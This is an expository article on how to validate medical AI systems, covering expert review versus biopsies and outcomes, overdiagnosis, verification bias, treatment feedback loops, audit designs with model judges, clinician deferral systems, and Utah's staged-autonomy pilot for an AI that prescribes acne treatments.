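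Health workers' reluctance to follow advice mattered less in Nigeria than it may have in Kenya. The Nigerian health workers changed more than half of their prescriptions, and following every recommendation would have added bad changes as well as good ones. In Kenya, if the panel was right about the red alerts, clinical officers might have prevented some treatment failures by following them more often, but we can't tell from the trial how many.

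Assessors who read the notes do not always favour the AI. Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 estimate the harm from the Nigerian plans, and like the on-site physicians, it found no significant improvement. The academic reviewers' preference may therefore have had more to do with how they valued blood pressure treatment than with how the notes were written.

Experts' approval was a poor guide to how much patients gained. In Kenya, the experts' grades clearly improved, but any benefit to patients was too small or too slow for a trial of nearly 10,000 patients to detect. In Nigeria, doctors who had only the notes saw an improvement, but doctors who had examined the patients mostly did not.

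A small benefit may still be worth paying for. Abaluck and colleagues conclude in the World Bank version of their paper that this kind of support is not yet a public health priority in low- and middle-income countries. But AI Consult's model fees were only four US cents per patient. If it prevented one treatment failure in every 1,000 patients, as in the example above, the fees would be $40 per failure prevented, before the costs of running the software and training staff. Antibiotic spending was also about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool.

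Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably give better advice. The health workers in both had much less training than physicians. Physicians might be better at spotting a bad recommendation, but they would also make fewer mistakes for the model to correct. Because a person made the final decision in every case, neither study can show how patients would fare if the AI worked alone, as Emanuel and colleagues expect it to.

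## How far tests, pathology and outcomes can be trusted, and how long they take

In Nigeria and Kenya, experts' approval was a poor guide to how much patients benefited, so a hospital might prefer to judge its AI by biopsies, laboratory results and deaths. These can also mislead, sometimes badly enough to make a poor model look good. Most of their weaknesses have known remedies, but these take time and money, and some require procedures the patient doesn't need.

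### Opinion inside the biopsy

Pathologists agree about some biopsies far more than others. An evidence review, *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, singles out a 2015 American study by Elmore and colleagues for its size. In that study, 115 pathologists each examined 60 breast biopsies from a set of 240, one slide per biopsy. Three leading specialists had already settled on a diagnosis for each biopsy. The table compares the pathologists' diagnoses with theirs.

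| Specialists' diagnosis | Same | Less serious | More serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no atypia | 87% | – | 13% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells, short of cancer) | 48% | 35% | 17% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), confined to the milk ducts | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 4% | – |

A biopsy is therefore a good check when an AI reports invasive cancer, but a weak one when it reports atypia. Before they discussed the biopsies, the three specialists all gave the same diagnosis for only 75% of them. Elmore and colleagues had no evidence that the specialists' diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes any better than the other pathologists' did.

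Pathologists probably do better in ordinary work. The researchers deliberately chose difficult specimens, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*. Atypia made up 30% of the set, compared with 4% to 10% of breast biopsies in practice. The DCIS review also covers six studies with more representative samples, in which pathologists misread 0% to 3.2% of benign lesions as DCIS.

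Even a 3% error rate in pathology can distort a model's score. Suppose 250 of 1,000 biopsied patients have cancer and a model classifies all 1,000 correctly. The pathologist recognises all 250 cancers but also diagnoses cancer in 3% of the 750 patients who don't have it, or about 22 people. The model appears to have missed those 22 cancers, so its measured sensitivity is 92% instead of 100%. If only 50 of the 1,000 patients had cancer, the same error rate would make the model appear to miss more than a third of cancers.

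Second opinions can reduce such errors, and pathologists can partly tell when they need one. In the study by Elmore and colleagues, pathologists' diagnoses matched the specialists' 82% of the time when they did not want a second opinion and 63% of the time when they did. An editorial cited by AHRQ PSNet recommends consulting colleagues on difficult cases and using molecular tests, which depend less on the pathologist's judgement.

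Discussion makes pathologists agree more, but that doesn't prove they are getting closer to the truth. El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, asked 13 British and Irish experts whether ten difficult breast biopsies showed atypia. Agreement was 64.1% at first and 77.2% after two meetings, though not everyone voted the second time. On one biopsy, the experts first voted 10–3 for atypia, then 6–3 against it. They had disagreed about whether the loss of the cells' normal orientation was evidence for or against atypia.

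Differences between pathologists cause a further problem when an AI is tested in several hospitals. Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025), in *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, describe plans for testing an AI that grades prostate biopsies. In earlier studies of such grading, agreement between pathologists, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.30 to 0.70. If the AI scores badly at one hospital, it may be failing on that hospital's slides, or the local pathologists may grade differently. To tell these apart, one lead pathologist regrades a sample of slides from every site. However, the lead pathologist's own habits then become part of the standard.

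### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Even if all pathologists agreed, a biopsy would not show which patients need treatment. Adamson and Welch argue in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* (2019) that cancer has no clean reference standard. Doctors want to know whether a tumour will cause symptoms or death, but a pathologist sees its cells at a single moment. Adamson and Welch say that an AI trained on pathologists' diagnoses will be more consistent than pathologists, but not necessarily closer to the truth (quoted in Health Imaging).

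Overdiagnosis means diagnosing a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. In *Overdiagnosis in Cancer*, Welch and Black describe two ways this can happen. The cancer may never progress, or it may progress so slowly that the patient dies of something else first. The second depends on the patient as well as the tumour. The same slow-growing cancer might be an overdiagnosis in a woman of 85 and a threat to a woman of 50, and a pathologist could not tell which by examining the cells.

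*Lost in digitization*, a review of digital pathology, distinguishes overdiagnosis from a false positive, which further investigation can expose. An overdiagnosed abnormality meets the criteria for the disease, so a second biopsy would only confirm it. Suppose an AI finds 12 cancers among 1,000 people and a radiologist finds 10, all confirmed by biopsy. The AI looks better, but if the two additional cancers would never have caused harm, finding them only led to two people getting treatment they didn't need.

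Doctors usually can't tell which patients were overdiagnosed. A patient who is well ten years after surgery may have been cured or may never have needed the operation. Researchers can estimate how many patients were overdiagnosed by comparing randomised groups over many years. In the Swedish mammography trial, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the comparison group by the end of the follow-up for interval cancers. If the AI simply found the extra 65 earlier, the comparison group should catch up in later screening rounds, as long as both groups have the same screening from then on. If the gap never closes, some of the 65 were probably overdiagnosed.

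Welch suggests another approach in Cancer World's *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis*, which is to use pathologists' disagreements instead of hiding them. For example, a developer could label a biopsy as uncertain when pathologists disagree about it, so that the model learns to report uncertainty rather than a confident diagnosis of cancer. That would make the model less overconfident about borderline cases, but it wouldn't show which of them are dangerous.

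### How the standard changes the score

A model's measured accuracy also depends on which reference standard researchers choose. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for detecting gastrointestinal luminal pathologies* (Parkash, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies of AI systems that look for polyps, tumours and other disease in the digestive tract.

| Reference standard | Studies | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity (95% confidence interval) |
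|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | 20 | 90.5% (86.5–93.4) | 93.3% (88.1–96.4) |
| Histopathology | 14 | 79.8% (38.2–96.2) | 97.6% (94.0–99.1) |

These figures are only weak evidence that checking AI against expert opinion makes it look better than it is. The figure for agreeing with experts is much higher than the figure for finding disease that a laboratory confirms, but the interval for histopathology runs from 38% to 96%, which includes the whole interval for expert opinion. The two rows also come from largely different studies, with different AI systems and diseases. Researchers are more likely to need histopathology for harder tasks, such as telling a small polyp from a potentially cancerous one, than for easier tasks, such as noticing that a polyp is there.

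A fairer comparison would apply both standards to the same patients. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia* (De Luca, Menna and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with 90 growths on the surface of the eye. Given pictures and a written description, GPT-4o classified 78.9% of them correctly as cancerous, precancerous or benign, judged by histopathology. Its agreement with a panel of three specialists had a kappa of 0.58, and the published counts give the same kappa for its agreement with histopathology. The specialists may have matched the pathology closely, or the paper may have reported one figure under two names. Neither possibility suggests that expert opinion made the model look more accurate than histopathology did.

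For cancer screening, researchers also have to decide how long to wait before they count a woman as healthy. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) compared three AI systems with radiologists on Swedish mammograms, using four lengths of follow-up. The radiologists' decisions stayed the same, but their sensitivity fell steeply as the follow-up grew longer.

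| Follow-up after the mammogram | Radiologists' sensitivity | Comparison with the AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 93% | Radiologists ahead |
| 24 months | 73% | Radiologists ahead |
| 36 months | 54% | About level |
| 48 months | 33% | – |

As in the London study, an early count favours the radiologists because it consists mostly of cancers they found themselves. The cancers they missed have had little time to cause symptoms, so the women who have them still count as healthy, and an AI that flags one of these women is marked wrong. For example, if the radiologists flagged 93 of the 100 cancers known after a year and none of the 72 that came to light later, their sensitivity would fall from 93% to 54%.

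Schurz and colleagues think this explains why an often-cited review by Freeman and colleagues found 94% of AI systems less accurate than radiologists. Schurz's group recommends following women for at least 36 months, which is sensible in Sweden because that period includes the next screening round, when other radiologists may find cancers the first ones missed. But the AI and the radiologists coming out level at 36 months isn't a reason to choose that period, since one of them may really be better. Longer follow-up also has a drawback, because some of the cancers diagnosed in the fourth year probably didn't exist when the mammogram was taken, so nobody could have found them. Researchers can guard against choosing whichever period suits them by fixing the main follow-up period in advance and reporting results for the others alongside it.

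### Patients who never have the definitive test

Biopsies provide information only about the people who have them. For example, doctors screen for prostate cancer with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), but they usually recommend a biopsy only if the level is above a set threshold. They therefore know little about how many men below the threshold have cancer, as *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* points out. Verification bias is the distortion that arises when the result under study determines which cases get the definitive test.

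Suppose a model examines 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill. It flags 80 of the ill people and 90 of the healthy ones. Everyone it flags has a biopsy, but only a tenth of the others do.

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all biopsied | 80 | 90 |
| Not flagged, biopsied | 2 | 81 |
| Not flagged, not biopsied | 18 | 729 |

The hospital has biopsy results for 82 ill people, and the model flagged 80 of them, so its sensitivity looks like 98%. It cleared 81 of the 171 healthy people who had biopsies, so its specificity looks like 47%. In fact, it flagged 80 of all 100 ill people and cleared 810 of all 900 healthy ones, so its true sensitivity is 80% and its true specificity is 90%. The hospital would think that the model hardly ever misses disease and raises far too many false alarms. It might then make the model flag fewer people, and the model would miss even more disease.

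To correct both figures, the hospital can weight each biopsied person by one divided by their chance of having a biopsy. A flagged person counts once, because the chance was 1. Each unflagged person with a biopsy counts ten times, because the chance was one in ten:

sensitivity = 80 / (80 + 2 × 10) = 80%

specificity = (81 × 10) / (90 + 81 × 10) = 90%.

This works only if the biopsied tenth resembles the other unflagged people. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, develop refinements of the method that rest on a version of the same assumption, that whether someone has the definitive test may depend on information the researchers have recorded but not on anything else connected with the disease. Suppose doctors chose the 83 unflagged people for biopsy because they looked unwell, and 10 of them were ill instead of 2.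 The same calculation would give 100 missed cases and a sensitivity of 44%. Choosing people at random prevents this bias. If no unflagged people have a biopsy, the calculation can't be done, because there is nobody to give extra weight to.

Researchers in India built this remedy into a study of cervical screening, described in *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*. The women had three screening tests, and the researchers randomly chose some of the women with negative results for the full examination. Only 670 women had biopsy results. For each combination of the three test results, the researchers weighted these women to represent first the 781 who had come for the examination and then all 2,331 in the study. Some women had refused a biopsy, so the researchers also had to assume that these women resembled the ones who accepted.

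Even a random sample may be too small, because a good model leaves few missed cases to find. A hospital therefore has to test more unflagged people to measure how often a better model misses disease. In the worked example, the estimate of sensitivity depends on two ill people in the sample. By chance, the sample might easily have contained none, which would have made the corrected sensitivity 100%, or four, which would have made it 67%. The chance of finding none is about one in eight, and the chance of finding four or more is similar. The simulation study on verification bias also concludes, in its full title, that the corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives.

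### When treatment changes the outcome

A patient's outcome depends partly on what doctors did, so doctors who act on a model's prediction may stop it from coming true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk, and 40 of them would deteriorate if doctors didn't act on the warnings. Doctors respond with fluids and medication, and only 20 deteriorate. The model then appears to overestimate the risk twofold, although its warnings protected 20 people.

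The opposite can also happen. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, the hospital adopts a model that predicts survival from the tumour's growth rate, and treats only those with the better prognosis. But fast-growing tumours, which have the worse prognosis, respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit most. The invented figures below illustrate this.

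| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after six months, slow-growing | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Alive after six months, fast-growing | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Chance that the model ranks a survivor above someone who died (ties count half) | 60% | 70% |

The model's measured performance has improved even though twenty more patients have died. It predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do badly, and they did even worse because they lost their treatment. A hospital that monitored only the accuracy of its predictions would consider the model a success.

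Good calibration doesn't show that a model improves decisions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simple setting in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. They prove that, in this setting, a model whose probabilities are accurate both before and after doctors start using it has not helped them make better decisions. If 40% of the patients with a predicted risk of 40% still deteriorate, either doctors treated them as before or the change in treatment made no difference.

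These outcomes can also bias the next model. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the hospital refuses ECMO and the patient dies. When developers retrain the model on such cases, it predicts a 0% chance for the next similar patient. By then, ECMO might have improved enough to save such patients, but the hospital would have no evidence of this because it no longer gives them ECMO.

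*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. It also suggests looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a predicted poor outcome. This would help with the ECMO example, but doctors probably had reasons for treating these patients, such as signs that a patient was stronger than the records showed. The patients might then have survived more because of such differences than because of the treatment.

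The difficulty also arises without feedback from a model, because a doctor never sees how the same patient would have done without the treatment, as Kaul and Khurshid pointed out. Suppose that, among 100 patients, 70 would recover with or without treatment, 15 only with it, 5 only without it, and 10 in neither case. If doctors treat all 100, 85 recover. The hospital might credit the treatment with all 85 recoveries, but 70 of those patients didn't need it, and 5 of the 15 patients who didn't recover would have done so without it.

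Randomisation fixes part of this. If chance decides who is treated, the two groups will be similar on average in everything else, including things nobody recorded. With enough patients, the difference between the groups' recovery rates estimates the average effect of the treatment:

85% − 75% = 10 percentage points.

But a trial would give the same result if treatment helped 10 patients in every 100 and harmed none. The trial doesn't show which patients benefited or whether the decision was right for any one of them. Randomised outcomes are therefore better suited to overseeing the system as a whole than to correcting individual cases.

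Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps patients by giving it to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Randomising caregivers instead of patients makes sense because a doctor who has learned from the model's predictions may treat all their patients differently. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts the model is easier but less reliable, since staff, drugs and patients may have changed in the meantime.

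Developers can also build models that predict how a patient would do under each available treatment. Such a model would have predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours lose the most when radiotherapy stops. Balcarcel and colleagues note that these models are ideally trained on data from randomised trials. Training them on ordinary records requires assuming that the records contain every important reason for doctors' choices, which is often doubtful.

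A test done before treatment avoids most of these problems. If a biopsy shows cancer, later chemotherapy doesn't change what the pathologist saw. A hospital checking a diagnosis should therefore prefer such a test to evidence that the patient recovered, since the recovery may be due to treatment, chance or the natural course of the illness.

### Waiting for the answer

The checks also differ enormously in speed. The waiting times below are typical rather than exact.

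| Check | Usual wait | Can it correct this patient's treatment? | Other ways it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid malaria test | 15 to 30 minutes | Yes | It can miss a mild infection or stay positive after a cure |
| Biopsy | Days to a few weeks | Usually, if the disease isn't moving fast | Pathologists may disagree, and the cancer may be harmless |
| Interval cancer | Up to three years in the NHS | No | The cancer may not have existed at the time of the scan |
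| Death | Months to decades | No | Treatment and other diseases affect it |

At a Nairobi clinic, a clinician can use a malaria test to correct both the AI's diagnosis and their own before a feverish child goes home. An interval cancer, which is diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due, comes too late for that and can only help the screening service measure how much disease it is missing.

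Rare outcomes also require large numbers of patients. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether treatment fails for 2% of patients or 3%. With a conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of patients it needs in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. For 2% and 3%, that is 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 per group. Other rates give very different numbers.

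| Failure rates | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | About 290 |
| 2% and 3% | About 3,800 |
| 2% and 2.5% | About 13,800 |

A hospital that enrolled 100 patients a week would take almost a year and a half to fill both groups for the middle row, and then it would have to wait for the outcomes. The Kenyan trial's low failure rate created the same difficulty. Randomising clinicians makes matters worse, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results and so provide less information than unrelated patients. If each clinician treats *m* patients and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

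1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 50 patients per clinician and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so the hospital would need about 7,600 patients per group instead of 3,800. A more common outcome, such as days until a patient feels well, would require fewer patients, but the hospital would need to be sure this outcome matters as much to patients as the rare one.

A hospital may be using a different model by the time a study's results arrive. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that planning, running and publishing a randomised trial can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date. Much smaller studies have the same problem. De Luca and colleagues published their results for GPT-4o in October 2026, after OpenAI had released both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. They recorded only the total numbers of right and wrong answers, so they can't compare a newer model with GPT-4o lesion by lesion.

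A hospital can still test a new model on stored scans or notes from patients whose diagnoses are now known, as the London researchers did with mammograms from 2016. This works for checking diagnoses, but less well for judging what would have happened to a patient treated differently. If a patient was admitted under the old model and would have been sent home under the new one, the records don't show how he would have done at home.

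The hospital can at least count such disagreements. If the new model would change the treatment of 1% of patients and has no other effect on patients, the overall failure rate can't rise by more than one percentage point, even if every changed decision is wrong. That limit may be reassuring when failures are common and minor. But if treatment currently fails for 2% of patients, the rate could still rise to 3%, which is the difference that needed 3,800 patients per group to detect.

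Test results can also go out of date while the model stays the same. Schurz and colleagues set each AI system's threshold using mammograms from one manufacturer's machines, then applied it to mammograms from another's. When they switched from GE to Philips machines, false positives rose by 63% to 442%, depending on the AI. In the other direction, the systems detected 13% to 33% fewer cancers. A hospital that buys new scanners therefore needs new evidence even if it keeps its software. The quickest way to get it may be to run the AI on a few thousand local scans before anyone relies on the results.

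### The harm of testing

Some tests injure people. A biopsy can cause bleeding or infection, a colonoscopy occasionally tears the bowel, and some scans use radiation. A patient who is probably ill may accept such a risk, but correcting verification bias requires testing people who are probably well. In the worked example, the hospital biopsied 83 people whom the model had not flagged, and 81 of them were healthy. If one biopsy in every 100 caused a serious complication, the hospital would injure nearly one person for every two missed cases it found.

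Testing fewer people reduces the harm but makes the estimate less reliable. If the hospital biopsied one unflagged person in 50 instead of one in ten, it would do about 17 biopsies and would probably find no missed cases. It could instead use a scan or a blood test and biopsy only people with abnormal results. But without biopsies for the rest, it would overlook any disease that both the model and the simpler test had missed. Following people over time avoids unnecessary biopsies but takes several years.

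A test can also do harm through the follow-up it leads to. Pathologists had originally diagnosed flat epithelial atypia in the ten biopsies in El Sheikh and colleagues' study. In the UK, a woman with this borderline diagnosis has a second procedure to remove or sample more tissue. If that finds no cancer, doctors recommend a mammogram every year for five years. A woman whose pathologist sees no atypia in the same kind of tissue goes back to routine screening. A biopsy prompted by an AI may therefore lead to years of further tests because of a finding on which 13 experts could not agree.

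## Ways to combine expert judgement with tests and outcomes

A hospital can't give every patient a definitive test, but it can choose whom to test and rely on the judgement of people or models for the rest. Depending on whom it tests, it can use 200 tests to compare the accuracy of two judges precisely, or to compare them less precisely but get a somewhat better estimate of how often each is wrong.

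### Testing only the disagreements

Testing only the cases on which two judges disagree can show which is more accurate, but not how accurate either one is. Suppose a model and a panel of clinicians each diagnose the same 1,000 patients. They agree on 900 diagnoses, 60 of which are wrong without anyone knowing. The hospital tests the other 100 patients and finds that the model was right in 70 cases and the panel in 30.

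| | Model | Panel | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting every agreement as correct | 97% | 93% | 4 points |
| True accuracy | 91% | 87% | 4 points |

The model's lead over the panel is correct, but the 60 shared errors make both scores six points too high. They also exaggerate how many fewer mistakes the model makes. It makes 90 to the panel's 130, or about 30% fewer, but appears to make 30 to the panel's 70, which is less than half as many.

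Microbiologists had a long argument about this error. DNA-amplification tests had begun to detect infections that laboratory cultures missed, and each of those infections would count as a false positive if culture was the reference standard. Researchers therefore retested the samples on which the two methods disagreed, corrected the culture results accordingly and recalculated the new test's accuracy. This procedure, called discrepant analysis, was widely used for such tests when Hadgu's paper *Discrepant analysis* criticized it as biased. Hadgu (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, repeated the criticism and endorsed another researcher's demonstration that the procedure can greatly inflate a test's apparent sensitivity and specificity.

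The FDA's guidance on diagnostic studies gives an example with 220 people, 51 of them ill. A new test and an older one agree on 211 people but are both wrong about seven of them, including six ill people whom both tests miss. If researchers retest only the nine people on whom the tests disagree and correct the older test's results, the new test seems to detect 45 of 46 ill people (98%), when it actually detects 44 of 51 (86%). Retesting finds only one of its seven misses. The FDA also points out that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise the apparent agreement, because rechecking only disagreements can create agreements but never remove them.

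The FDA is stricter about the choice of umpire than Glasziou and colleagues, who accept an imperfect one as long as it favours neither side. The FDA considers that a retest provides little or no usable information unless it is a reference standard. That seems too strict for a simple comparison of two judges, but a regulator has reason to be cautious because studies rarely prove that their umpire was fair.

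Some test developers now publish retest results without using them to improve the test's score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) reports further laboratory tests on samples where a new joint infection test disagreed with the comparison method, but leaves the original performance figures unchanged. An AI developer could do the same for cases where a model disagrees with an expert panel.

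### Adding a random audit

To measure the errors that the model and the panel share, the hospital has to test some of the patients on whom they agreed. Suppose it picks 100 of those 900 patients at random and finds that the model and the panel were both wrong about seven. Scaled up to all 900, that is 63 shared errors, which gives an accuracy of 90.7% for the model and 86.7% for the panel, both close to the true figures.

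The estimate is rough. Seven errors in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%, so the model's accuracy could be between about 85% and 94%, which excludes 97%. The chance that an audit of this size would miss the problem by finding no shared errors is about one in 1,000. The model's four-point lead doesn't depend on the audit.

The hospital has now used 200 tests. It could instead have used them on an audit sample of 200 patients picked at random, regardless of the model's output or the panel's judgement. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for these 1,000 patients.

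| Patients tested | Model's accuracy | Model's lead over the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 100 disagreements | Unknown | Exact |
| 100 disagreements and 100 random agreements | ±4.1 points | Exact |
| 200 random patients | ±3.5 points | ±3.9 points |

The plain audit sample measures the model's accuracy slightly better, but it leaves the four-point lead barely distinguishable from zero. A hospital choosing between a model and a panel should therefore first test the cases where the two disagree. A hospital that has already chosen the model and wants to know how often it fails may do better to pick all the patients for its audit at random.

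Clinicians who read the same files as the AI might repeat its errors, so the audit needs test results or later follow-up wherever they exist. When clinicians must act as auditors, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend hiding the AI's verdict from them. They cite a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. They also advise reporting random and high-risk samples separately. If an auditor finds errors in 2 of 50 random cases and 10 of 50 high-risk cases, the combined error rate of 12% describes neither group.

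### Correcting cheap judgements with a few tests

A model judge can grade 10,000 diagnoses in the time a laboratory takes to confirm a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a large number of cheap judgements with a small number of true answers. The estimate is

average judgement over all cases + average of (truth − judgement) over the audited cases.

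Suppose the judge approves 95% of a model's 10,000 diagnoses, and the hospital establishes the true diagnosis for 400 patients picked at random. In those 400 cases, the judge approved 24 wrong diagnoses and rejected 4 right ones, so it approved 20 too many, or five percentage points. The model's corrected accuracy is 95% − 5% = 90%.

Survey statisticians have long used the same correction, as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge. They extended it to medians and regression, among other quantities, and showed how to calculate valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about how the judge works. For an average, the 95% margin is

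1.96 × √(variance of (judgement − truth) / n + variance of judgement / N),

where n is the number of audited cases and N the number with only a judgement. With the figures above, this comes to ±2.6 points. Had the hospital ignored the judge and used only its 400 test results, the margin would have been ±2.9 points. The 10,000 judgements were worth about 120 additional tests.

That is less than one might expect from so many judgements. When 90% of diagnoses are right, a judge can approve nearly everything and seldom be wrong, so most approvals add little information. A judge's usefulness depends on whether it notices the wrong diagnoses. In the next table, 90% of the diagnoses are right, and each judge approves 95% of all diagnoses.

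| Judge | Margin with the simple correction | Margin with the best weighting |
|---|---|---|
| None, 400 tests only | ±2.9 points | – |
| Approves 95% at random | ±3.7 points | ±2.9 points |
| Rejects 40% of wrong diagnoses and 1% of right ones | ±2.6 points | ±2.5 points |
| Rejects half of wrong diagnoses and no right ones | ±2.2 points | ±2.2 points |

With the judge in the second row, the simple correction is worse than having no judge. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by giving the judge a weight chosen from the data. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the tests. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the judge is biased.

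*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the method to model judges and derives the margin from how often the judge classifies good and bad answers correctly. A hospital can use such formulas to work out how many tests it needs. For a margin of ±2 points, it would need about 860 without a judge and about 680 with the judge from the worked example. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who plan a study as if the predictions were true answers will collect too few real ones. Treating the 10,000 approvals as true would give an incorrect estimate of 95%, with a margin of less than half a point.

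The correction works only if the audited cases resemble the rest, which random selection ensures. If doctors chose whom to test, the hospital would first have to correct for verification bias. The developers must also leave the audited cases out of the judge's training. If they adjust the judge until it gets those 400 cases right, the gap between its verdicts and the truth will shrink in the audited cases but may remain as large as before in the other 10,000.

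The method also can't improve on whatever the auditors treat as the truth. Buckley and colleagues improved their judge's performance on one diagnostic task with just 93 physician-scored answers on two cases. A hospital could correct such a judge with more physician scores, but this would only improve its estimate of how often physicians approve of the answers.

Even with perfect tests, the corrected figure describes only the system as a whole. In the example, about 600 of the 9,500 approved diagnoses are wrong, but the calculation doesn't show which ones. The figure may also hide a minority of patients whom the system serves badly, because an average gap of five points could come from a gap of 50 points in one tenth of patients and no gap in the rest. About 40 of the 400 audited patients would belong to that tenth, enough to notice a gap of 50 points but far too few to notice one of five.

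### Learning whom to trust

Confirmed diagnoses can also help a hospital decide whether to rely on the AI or a clinician for each new patient. CoDoC, a system that Dvijotham and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, learns this from past cases. For each case, it needs the AI's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the confirmed diagnosis, but not the scan. It finds the scores at which clinicians did better than the AI. When a new patient's score falls in that range, CoDoC defers to a clinician. Otherwise, it uses the AI's answer.

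An invented example with 1,000 past patients shows how it works.

| AI's score for disease | Patients | AI right | Clinicians right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 98% | 95% |
| Middling | 200 | 70% | 80% |
| High | 100 | 92% | 88% |

The AI alone is correct for 918 patients and the clinicians alone for 913. If the AI refers only the patients with mid-range scores to clinicians, the total rises to 938.

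Using records from British breast screening, Dvijotham and colleagues estimated that CoDoC would cause 25% fewer false positives than two readers with arbitration, miss no more cancers and reduce clinicians' workload by 66%. These estimates rely on past decisions by clinicians who did not know that an AI would later select their cases. Jabbour and colleagues found signs that clinicians do worse when they are told that a model has deferred a case to them, so the benefit in a live clinic could be smaller.

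Later methods by Mou and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues relax some of CoDoC's assumptions, but they also need confirmed diagnoses. When the AI handles most cases, a hospital could keep learning about its clinicians by sending, say, one patient in 50 to a clinician regardless of the AI's score, then finding out what the patient had. The hospital would lose a little accuracy on those patients, but it would know when the clinicians or the model had changed.

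The same records can determine how much each member of a panel counts. If the members make their mistakes independently and are as accurate on ill patients as on healthy ones, the best weight for a member who is right in a share *a* of yes-or-no cases, before considering how common the disease is, is

log(a / (1 − a)).

Suppose one member of a panel is right 90% of the time and the other four are each right 70% of the time. A simple majority vote is right 89.0% of the time, slightly less often than the best member alone. If the votes are weighted so that the other four overrule the best member only when they all disagree with her, the panel is right 91.7% of the time.

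Weighting members by their test results is safer than weighting them by how often they agree with one another, which can give the most weight to members who share a mistake. The hospital can also use the results to see which members make mistakes on the same cases, and count two such members as less than two independent votes. But this method needs enough tested cases for each person. Distinguishing a member who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 70% takes about 60 cases each, and distinguishing 85% from 80% takes about 900. Few clinicians will ever have 900 recent diagnoses that someone has checked. A hospital could fairly use these weights to separate a strong model from weak readers, but it could hardly use them to rank its consultants.

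The members also have to judge similar patients. A specialist who receives only the cases that no one else could resolve will have a worse record than a colleague with easy ones, so weighting opinions by raw accuracy would give too little weight to the specialist, whose judgement the hospital needs most.

### Staged autonomy in Utah

A regulator can gradually reduce the checks on an AI as its record improves. Utah began a pilot of this kind in October 2026 with Nolla Health, a New York company whose AI diagnoses and treats acne. Adults upload photographs of their faces and answer health questions. The AI then rates the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Each prescription carries a clinician's name, but after the first stage no clinician has to see it before it is sent.

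| Patients | Check | What the check rests on |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Physicians approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy | Physicians' opinion |
| Next 400 | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews the prescriptions weekly | Physicians' opinion |
| All later patients | A physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month | Physicians' opinion |
| Everyone, throughout | Weekly check-ins and reports of side effects | Patients' results |

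The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that two physicians must independently approve each prescription in the first stage. Before the AI can move to the second stage, it must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and have missed no "hard stops", the rules that keep it from treating certain patients, such as those who are pregnant or have severe acne. If a severe side effect occurs, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription.

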